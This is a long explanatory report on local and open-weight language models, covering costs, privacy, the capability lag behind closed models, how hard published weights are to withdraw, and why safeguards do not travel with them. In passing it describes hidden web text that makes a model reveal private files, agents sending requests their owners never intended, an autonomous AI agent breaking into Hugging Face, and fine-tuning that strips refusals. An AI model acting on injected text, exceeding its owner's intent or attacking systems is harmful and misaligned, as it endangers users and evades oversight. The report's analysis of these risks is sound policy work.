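Hosts serve many customers with each reading of the model's weights, which lowers the cost per token. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the saving with Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, on two H100s that rent for $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second, because the same machine produced over 17 times as many tokens for the same rent.

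Estimates that ignore idle capacity make private hardware look too cheap. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares the cost of a machine with what an API would charge for every token the machine could produce during working hours. Few owners would otherwise buy that many tokens. If a machine produces only a tenth of the tokens it could, each one costs its owner ten times as much as it would at full capacity.

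Renting a whole accelerator has the same problem. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, calculate that an A100, an older data-centre accelerator, costs about $2,241 a month to rent. To break even against an API that charges $0.60 per million tokens, the card would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month, or 14.9 billion if the API charges $0.15. They estimate that one card can produce only 288 million a month.

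That estimate looks too low given their own speed measurements. If 200 users each received 20 tokens per second, the card would produce about 7 billion tokens a month at 70% use. It could then pay for itself compared with the more expensive API, but not the cheaper one. However, few organisations have 200 people using a model at all hours, while a host can combine demand from thousands of customers.

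Sharing a GPU makes each user's text appear more slowly. On Knoop and Holtmann's RTX 5090, total output rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second as the number of simultaneous users went from 16 to 64, but each user's speed halved to about 28 tokens per second. Overloading a GPU also makes users wait much longer for text to start appearing. On the A100, Olympio and colleagues measured a typical wait for the first token of 0.09 seconds with 200 users and 12 seconds with 500.

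People who run a model on their own graphics card don't wait behind other users' requests, but a slow card can still delay responses. In Knoop and Holtmann's test with eight simultaneous requests of about 8,000 tokens each, the first token took 0.45 seconds to appear on an RTX 5090 and 9.7 seconds on an RTX 5060 Ti. A single user would wait less, but the cheaper 5060 Ti would still be slower.

### Who keeps a record of the conversation?

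Local use is more private mainly because no company stores everyone's conversations. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case mentioned earlier were a sample. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to allow this. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

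The sample went to more than one group of opponents. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) also objected to giving the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action. De-identification removes details such as names, which gives users some protection, but what they write about their work or health may still reveal who they are.

Courts have made similar demands in other disputes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that music publishers obtained an order for five million samples of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. It also describes an earlier order, in force from May to September 2025, that required OpenAI to preserve its logs. A company's usual deletion schedule therefore doesn't guarantee that it will delete a conversation on time.

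Users still face this problem when a host runs an open-weight model. Cooley notes that hosts may offer contractual protection and established security, but that using one raises the same privacy questions as using any outside supplier. A host that deletes prompts immediately has little to hand over, but customers have to trust that it does so, and a court could order it to stop deleting them.

A large share of open-weight use happens through hosting companies. Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to different models, reported that open-weight models rose from 7% of its token traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin. These figures cover only one company's customers and exclude models on people's own machines. The customers get a choice of hosts and often a lower price, but their prompts still leave their computers and pass through the gateway company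 as well as the host.

When an organisation runs a model itself, an employee's conversations are private from outsiders but not necessarily from the employer. A court can also order people and organisations that run their own models to produce any logs they have kept. But because no one company holds the conversations of millions of local users, the court has to order each person or organisation separately, and each of them knows about the order.

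### What does a local user still depend on?

A user who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running that model for as long as their computer lasts. They depend on others again when they want a newer model or a new machine. In their study of llama.cpp, Lee and colleagues describe this as "open at the edge, captured at the center". They argue that people can now run models outside the cloud, but a few organisations control what makes this practical. Their evidence includes the program's code changes, company statements and developers' discussions.

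Model developers seldom write the code that llama.cpp needs to run their new models. Lee and colleagues found that, across 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each, developers made only 6.7% of the changes, and the median developer contributed nothing to its own family. The program's core team made 34.4%, and people with no known affiliation made 30.2%. Local users therefore rely on a small team and on volunteers, while a host's customers can leave this work to the host.

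Chip makers also influence which computers run models well. Vulkan is an open standard for programming graphics cards from several manufacturers. NVIDIA made almost none of llama.cpp's Vulkan changes at first, but by 2026 it was making about half. One of its changes added a feature that works only with NVIDIA's chips and drivers. A user who chooses Vulkan may therefore still get the best results on NVIDIA hardware.

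The third dependence is on Hugging Face, where most users find their models. Its staff contributed the script that converts the site's models into llama.cpp's format and a feature that downloads them directly. In February 2026 the company hired llama.cpp's founder and core team. By then, individual contributors made about 30% of the changes to llama.cpp, down from 65% in the project's first months.

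These figures are good evidence of concentration but weaker evidence of capture. Lee and colleagues describe no case of Hugging Face or NVIDIA blocking a model or a competitor's chip, and they acknowledge that counts of code changes do not measure adoption or strategic importance. The program also keeps its permissive licence, so other developers could copy the code and continue without Hugging Face. But they would need enough skilled people to maintain it, and the founder's earlier company had struggled to secure lasting support.

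The argument became stronger in September 2026, when NVIDIA bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, as Gillin reports. Lee and colleagues had attributed much of the site's influence to its neutrality between competing chip and cloud companies. They noted that it had reportedly refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA to avoid one dominant investor. NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used AI chips, now also owns the main site for downloading models and the company that hired llama.cpp's core developers.

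NVIDIA also decides how many gaming cards to make. Tom's Hardware checked retailers for *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* and found the card missing even from NVIDIA's own shop. To reduce dependence on NVIDIA, Lee and colleagues propose public funding for the software and a rule that developers of large open models supply working code for at least one non-NVIDIA platform. Neither measure would affect people who are content with their current model and computer.

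### Safety and upkeep

Local users lose the safety work that a host does for all its customers. According to Cooley, an organisation that runs its own model takes on tasks such as controlling access, monitoring use, blocking inappropriate content and fixing security weaknesses. It may also lose a supplier's promise to cover legal claims over the model's output. A large company can assign these tasks to staff, but a person running a model on a laptop may not know they exist.

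Monitoring can protect the user as well as other people. A host that watches for unusual activity may notice that somebody has stolen a customer's account, or that a customer's AI agent has begun sending requests its owner never intended. On a private machine, nobody will notice unless the owner keeps logs and reads them. Without monitoring, deliberate misuse is also harder to detect.

People who run a model on their own device also give up having a host update it for them. Suppose somebody finds that hidden text on a web page can make a model reveal private files. A host can add a filter or replace the model for every customer on the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's computer, so old copies stay vulnerable until their owners hear about the problem and act. Owners also have to install security fixes for the program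 that runs the model.

Some users want a model that stays the same. A hospital that runs the model itself can keep the version it has tested for summarising notes, while a host might replace that version and force the hospital to repeat its tests. On phones, the model often comes inside an app, and the app's maker can update both together. The phone's owner gets fixes with little effort, but the maker can also change or remove the model.

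## How quickly do capabilities move from data centres to personal devices?

On standard tests, the best model that fits on a single gaming graphics card has typically matched the best closed model of six to twelve months earlier. This delay has two parts. First, a developer of open-weight models has to catch up with the best closed model, usually with a model that needs a data-centre server. Then someone has to get similar results from a model small enough for a personal computer or a phone.

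### From closed models to open-weight ones

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each day in the period, it measured the lag by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

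This test is generous because an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open-weight model had to score higher in only 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5's score but lower than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

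The average difference in score was 8 points. By a separate Epoch AI calculation, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The true gap may be larger, because companies do not always release their most capable closed models and Epoch cannot score models without results.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking ability. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

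AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. AISI has only a few such simulations, so it gives these results less weight.

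Overall, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns against applying this figure to other abilities and does not treat it as a forecast. In April 2026 it saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and it does not know whether open-weight models will repeat them.

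Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are private. An analysis of 17 benchmarks counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of a series of scores. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same scores 4.3 months later. By 2026 the lag was 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The range for public tests is consistent with Epoch's two estimates of four and six months.

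Training a model on public test questions, or on tasks that closely resemble them, raises its test scores more than its general ability. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models plausibly do this more than their closed competitors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an example. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

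Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also measure different skills. Opus 4.8 led by 12 points even on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test. Private tests can also understate open-weight models' abilities, because testers often use an outside host to keep their questions from the developer, and some hosts run models with subtle faults. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and still found the large gap on PortBench.

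CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results that are close to this. In September 2026 Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking. Six or seven months therefore seems a better estimate of the first lag than four, and the lag may be longer for unfamiliar work.

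It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell, but Epoch's rose slightly, from an average of three months and about 7 points in its October 2025 estimate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new period of AI development. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, then 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the first models of the current period of AI agents. Six months is about 70% of 8.5, so the halving is less regular than the paper suggests. These figures also measure the time taken to match a fixed model, and closed developers had released better models by then.

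A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined test score. This matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5, by then the best closed model, scored 60.

### From a server to one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the whole delay from the best closed model to a single gaming card was 6 to 12 months. That includes the first lag, which was then about three months on Epoch's generous test, so the second was very roughly three to nine months.

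Epoch worked out which models would fit on the best gaming card of the time, with 4-bit weights and a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch drew one trend line through the best scores of models within the limit and another through the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between the two lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

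Two models in Epoch's data show how much the lag can depend on the test. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, came out in July 2025 and fits on an RTX 5090. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B came out in August 2025 and is small enough for a phone.

| Test | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | Hunyuan-4B (August 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74% | 75% | 61% | 60% |
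| MMLU-Pro | 82% | 84% | 52% | 77% |

EXAONE nearly matched o1 on both tests about seven months later. Hunyuan-4B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on science questions after about nine months. On MMLU-Pro, it was closer to Claude 2.1, which scored 50% in November 2023, so its lag on that test was about 20 months.

Epoch's list of its research, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer measurement for gaming cards, but a rough estimate is possible from its index, the ECI. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted form of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which would take up about 18 GB at 4 bits. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9 on the ECI. The first closed model clearly above that level was OpenAI's o3, in April 2025. An open-weight model with 235 billion parameters followed in July, and a model that fits on one card came close seven months after that.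 The total delay was about ten months, but the margin of error on these scores could shift it by several months.

The delay looks much shorter in a more recent case. Qwen3.8-27B, the laptop-sized model from August 2026, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than GLM-5.2, according to the investor and blogger Tomasz Tunguz. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters and was two months older. It had matched GPT-5.4 from March, so a laptop-sized model reached GPT-5.4's level on this index after about five months.

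There is less evidence for phones. *Pocket Power* (Tunguz, 2026) gives a delay of 23 months, but bases this on a single pair of models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B matching GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, Hunyuan-4B beat GPT-4o's score of 49% after only 15 months. Models that run on phones probably gain a skill between nine months and two years after the best closed models, depending on how much knowledge the skill requires.

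The measured delay also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Tunguz (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, which runs in 12 GB of memory, matches Claude Opus 4.1 and came out three months after it. He dates Opus 4.1 to December 2025, but Anthropic released it in August, so the delay was about seven months. Opus 4.1 was also not the best model of its time on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark Tunguz uses. It scored about 77%, which OpenAI's o3-mini had reached in January 2025. A model that matched that score in early 2026 would be about 13 months behind the best closed models.

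### Why smaller models keep improving

Developers now train small models on far more text. In 2022 researchers calculated that training a model of a given quality took the least computing power with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A developer who expects many people to run the model can use much more text and fewer parameters. Training then takes more computing power, but the model needs less to run and fits on smaller machines. By August 2025 recent open-weight models were using about 20 times the 2022 ratio of data to parameters, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. As Cloutier and colleagues note, it came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

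Distillation transfers skills from a large model to a smaller one. The developer has the large model answer many questions, often with its full reasoning, and trains the small model to produce the same text. This gives the small model millions of words of worked solutions, which are rare in ordinary writing. DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter R1 to train a version of Qwen2.5-32B this way. In Epoch AI's data, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond and the distilled version scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, the score rose only from 70% to 74%, which suggests distillation passed on R1's way of reasoning better than its knowledge.

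Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can shorten both lags. A company can buy answers from a closed model through its API and train on them. Even if the terms of service forbid this, the company can continue until the developer notices and closes its account. Once a large model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware to run it can generate as many answers as they like, and the developer can't cut them off. Each strong open-weight release therefore makes it easier to train the next small model.

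Reasoning training has helped small models too. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward it for solving them. The model learns to write out and check intermediate steps. Longer answers take more time, but the only extra memory they need is for a larger cache, which suits a device with little memory and only one user. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

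Better chips have contributed less. The largest model that fits on the card rose from about 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 to about 40 billion on the RTX 5090, and quantisation lets both cards hold much larger models than they could at 16 bits. But models have also improved greatly on machines with the same amount of memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on Hugging Face by a member of the site, reports that the best open-weight model for a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in the two years to May 2026. The article describes this as ability doubling every 10.7 months. That goes too far, since a score of 40 does not mean a model is twice as able as one that scores 20, but the improvement is clearly large.

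### What may not carry over

A small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and better training can only partly make up for this. On some coding tests, Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B, a model nearly 15 times its size and two or three months older. But the larger model still did better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning (Osman, 2026, write-up of a talk, in *The Desktop Frontier*). Web search can supply missing facts, but it requires an internet connection and the user gives up some privacy.

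Small models may also do worse on long tasks they must complete without help. Even GLM-5.2, a cloud-scale model, stalled after step 11 of AISI's 32-step attack. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Longer tasks also need a larger key-value cache. Epoch allowed about 6.6 GiB for the cache (a gibibyte is slightly larger than a gigabyte). At 20,000 tokens, the cache would need about 15 GiB, leaving room on an RTX 5090 for a model of only about 25 billion parameters.

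A model that matches another's test scores may still be less useful to people. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay in ordinary use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. The 12.4-month delay on LM Arena, which is based on people's preferences, is consistent with this. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, partly because of Anthropic's software around the model, which people who download an open-weight model do not get.

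Some small models are also slow to reach the right answer. In one of Tunguz's tests, a local model with 35 billion parameters produced 993 tokens to give a six-word answer about how to handle a message.

### When could the strongest models' abilities reach a personal computer?

The past trend gives a rough date for the abilities of a closed model from spring 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April, scores 159.4 on the ECI, and the one-card model from February scores 144.9. If the best one-card models improve at a steady rate, the wait is:

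months = 12 × (closed model's score − one-card model's score) ÷ points gained per year

If one-card models improve by 14 points a year, the rate for the best models of any size, one would match GPT-5.5 Pro after about 12 months, around March 2027. At 10 points a year, the date would be August 2027, and at 6 points, mid-2028. Epoch's delay of 6 to 12 months gives a range of October 2026 to April 2027. Closed developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 Pro, and even at 14 points a year, one-card models would need another year to match every 14 points those developers gain.

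These dates refer to test scores, and they are least reliable for sudden jumps in ability. Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. Until then, they know only how long the lag has lasted so far. AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 therefore cannot show when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview at hacking, let alone when a model on a gaming PC will.

In 2026, Ahmad Osman, whose company Osmantic sells software for running models locally, forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. He relies partly on the "densing law", a finding that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to 40 billion would take 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months. Counting from GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, that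 gives September 2027.

Osman's date follows from the law, but the law may not apply. It is based on tests of 51 models, before any training as assistants, on five public benchmarks. According to the write-up of Osman's talk, this result does not set a schedule for future models or for work by coding agents. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8-27B had already passed GLM-5.2 by August 2026, more than a year ahead of the forecast. Either Osman was far too cautious, or the index does not measure much of what he means by a model as capable as GLM-5.2. CAISI's results make the second explanation plausible, since GLM-5.2 looked level with Opus 4.8 on one test and far behind it on another. Running Qwen3.8-27B on PortBench would help show which explanation is right.

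A June 2026 blog post, *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, allows more time. It assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind on benchmarks, and separately considers what an average laptop could run. An average laptop has much less memory than a computer with an RTX 5090, so a later date is reasonable. However, four months may be too short, because open-weight models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests.

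All these projections also depend on companies continuing to publish strong models. Alibaba already offers some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. If closed developers restrict access to their best models, competitors will have fewer answers to distil from, and both lags could grow. The memory shortage could delay wider use by keeping suitable cards expensive.

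## Why is a published model so hard to withdraw?

A developer can withdraw a closed model by changing what runs on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later. When the paper was written, the model was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw those copies.

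### How copies spread

A developer releases a model by uploading its parameter files to a model hub, usually with a configuration file and a licence. Until then, the developer can still switch the model off for everyone. Moonshot had that option with Kimi K3 for eleven days, until it published the weights on 27 July 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

Each download creates a complete, identical copy of the model. The hub has no record of what happens to that copy next. The person who downloaded it can upload it to another hub, put it on a company server or give it to a friend on a drive. People also share models through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system that splits a file into small pieces. Everyone who downloads the pieces can also send them to others, so no central server has to hold the file. The model remains available as long as the people sharing it have all the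 pieces between them.

Other people soon publish altered versions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives. People made the derivatives in these trees by fine-tuning models, quantising them, training adapters for them, or merging them (combining the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging). Fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions are complete models that keep working if the original disappears, but an adapter's users still need a copy of the original.

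Many derivatives have derivatives of their own, such as a quantised copy of a fine-tuned model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models at least two steps away from the original. Anyone who searches only for direct copies will miss these models.

Converted copies of a model can appear on the day it is released. When Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025, LM Studio Community, a group that converts models for use on personal computers, created copies of the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions the same day, according to Hugging Face records. The group may have received the files in advance. Its copy of the 12-billion-parameter version has recorded about 1.26 million downloads, none of which depended on Google's own page. *Racing to Release* (2026) counted 66,935 derivatives of 805 models, an average of about 83 each, all published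 within a year of the original model. The count excludes copies that almost nobody had downloaded or liked.

Alibaba's Qwen family is much larger. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba told Bloomberg it had published more than 460 Qwen models, with more than three billion downloads in six months. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives on its own site, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day. Alibaba's total probably includes other sites.

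In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 when it included every model that uploaders had tagged with the name. Someone who wanted to remove the whole family would therefore have no definitive list.

The figure of three billion downloads overstates how many people hold a copy, because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the August report, mentions a small model for text search with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and only 5,156 likes. The number of independent publishers matters more for a withdrawal than the number of downloads. The Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen models in the format that llama.cpp uses, so more than 99.8% would remain if Alibaba deleted all 54.

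### The LLaMA leak

Meta's first LLaMA models are a useful test of whether a model can be withdrawn, because Meta had not published them and tried to stop the copying. On 24 February 2023 it offered four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to all four on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users quickly put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face.

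Meta responded with takedown requests. In a notice of 20 March 2023, it asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository (a project's online folder) that it said hosted the model or helped people download it (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the repository, and Meta stated that most or all of the copies also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law behind such notices, generally protects hosting companies from liability for their users' infringements if they remove the material promptly, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

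Hugging Face dealt publicly with the requests it received. In *Legal issue(s)* (osanseviero), a staff member posted Meta's complaint on the page of an application built on LLaMA and invited the application's owner and Meta to comment there. The post linked to a similar discussion about another user's copy of the model. Somebody later complained that the link was dead, which suggests that this copy had been removed.

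These removals did not affect the peer-to-peer copies. CyberScoop had already found LLaMA easy to download through various torrents, the small files that BitTorrent users exchange to find one another. Someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. llama.cpp appeared in the same month as Meta's notice, so people could soon run their copies at home. Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023.

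Meta's notices made copies harder to find on two of the sites where people would look first. There seems to be no estimate of how many people gave up as a result. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned and more than 100 experts helped to write, judges that removal from such sites is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can still get copies elsewhere (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The LLaMA case clearly supports the point about motivated users but provides little evidence about casual ones.

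Removal may also be temporary. An uploader who thinks a notice was mistaken can send GitHub a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has taken legal action. A developer that wants a contested copy to stay down must therefore be prepared to sue.

### What a developer or a state can still do

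The options differ mainly in whom they reach.

| Action | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official copy | People and software that follow the official link | Everyone who has a copy or knows another source |
| Ask hubs to remove other copies | People who search the well-known hubs | BitTorrent users, owners of private copies and uploaders who rename the files |
| Enforce the licence | Companies that openly sell or use the model | Anonymous users, and anyone whose use the licence allows |
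| Sue | People and companies that a court can identify and reach | Anonymous uploaders and many people abroad |
| Block a website | Most internet users in the country | People who get around the block or already have the files |

Meta had a stronger legal position over LLaMA than most developers of open-weight models would have, because it had never given the public permission to copy the model. Developers usually give that permission when they publish their weights. Alibaba, for example, releases many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. The permission is irrevocable for people who keep to the licence's conditions. Alibaba can choose stricter terms for its next model, but it would have no good basis for a takedown notice against somebody who shares one already released under Apache 2.0.

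Some licences give developers more to enforce. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences permitting any use are becoming less common among downloaded models, and that licences with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses, have mostly taken their place. If a company openly breaks one of these policies, the developer can threaten to end its licence or take it to court, but the developer first has to find out about the breach.

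A lawsuit over weights would also face the unsettled question of whether copyright protects them. Copyright normally protects what people create, and training software calculates the weights. If copyright does not apply, a developer could still rely on the licence as a contract, but that might not bind someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

It can also be hard to decide whom to sue. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries. Suppose one person fine-tunes a model in Brazil, another quantises the result in Poland, and a third uses it for fraud in Canada. The original developer may have no connection with any of them. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes.

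Hubs can remove model versions modified for harm without a court order if their terms of service allow it, but they have to decide which versions qualify. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, describes GitHub's rule for code. GitHub bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers. A hub that took the same approach to models would leave many dual-purpose ones online.

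A state can also make internet providers block a website. Blocking a large hub would keep many people from downloading a dangerous model, but it would also cut them off from millions of harmless ones. Blocking a single page is more precise but easier to avoid, since anyone can upload the file under another name. Neither block affects copies already downloaded. By contrast, when a model runs on a company's servers, a government can order the company to restrict it, as happened with the brief ban on overseas access to Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026.

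### How the answer changes with the tier

A model that needs a data centre to run is still easy to store. The next table compares three models from earlier sections, with download times for a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

| Model | File at about 4 bits | Download time | Where a copy fits | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.4 TB | 31 hours | One 2 TB drive | One or more servers with several accelerators |
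| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.54 GB | 26 minutes | A USB stick | A gaming PC or a good laptop |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2 GB | Under 3 minutes | A phone | A phone |

The owner of the 2 TB drive can keep Kimi K3.1 Pro for years, but needs somewhere to run it. If the main hosts dropped the model, most of its users would lose access because they never had the weights. People who had saved the weights could still rent servers. Hyperstack quoted $64 an hour for running the earlier Kimi K3, which a small group could afford. A cloud company could refuse to rent to them, but only if it knew what they were running. Withdrawing a cloud-scale model can therefore reduce its use considerably, even though copies remain.

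None of this helps with a model small enough to run on a phone. The phone that stores the file can also run it, so nobody else needs to provide a server or an account. The file is no more conspicuous than a downloaded film. A state would have to find and search individual phones, and the owner could have another copy on a memory card.

Models that run on a gaming PC are almost as hard to withdraw as those that run on a phone. A gaming PC costs much more than a phone, but its owner does not need anyone's permission to run a model on it.

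Withdrawing a large model also achieves less if smaller versions of it remain available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with six smaller models distilled from it. Even if every copy of R1 vanished, those six would still have part of its ability and run on much cheaper machines.

Small models have many more copies in circulation than large ones, though how many more depends on the measure. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. Much of that gap exists because developers publish far more small models. Hugging Face's March report cites a comparison of popular models only, in which those with one to nine billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion. So even the largest popular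 models have too many copies for a developer to track down.

### Why safeguards do not travel with the weights

A host can protect a model with several safeguards, but only some of them, including refusals, are in the file that people download. The developer trains the model to refuse by showing it harmful requests along with suitable refusals, and adjusting the parameters until a refusal becomes the most probable answer. No separate mechanism blocks access to the model's knowledge, so anyone who has the parameters can adjust them again to remove the refusals. The Financial Times's 2026 tests, which The Irish Times reprinted, found that people could do this quickly and cheaply with leading open-weight models.

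Casper and colleagues note that thousands of published text models were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so a person who wants such a model doesn't have to make it. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. If a company fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service conversations, the model may become more willing to answer harmful requests, because the training changed some of the parameters that its refusals depend on.

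Filters are usually separate programs that check a model's prompts and answers. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, but people who run the model themselves decide whether to use it. Monitoring and account bans require an operator who keeps records and can refuse service, so they do not come with a downloaded model.

Running a model without a host's filters can also help defenders. According to The AI Wire, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished it with a quantised copy of the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

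### Can developers build safeguards that last?

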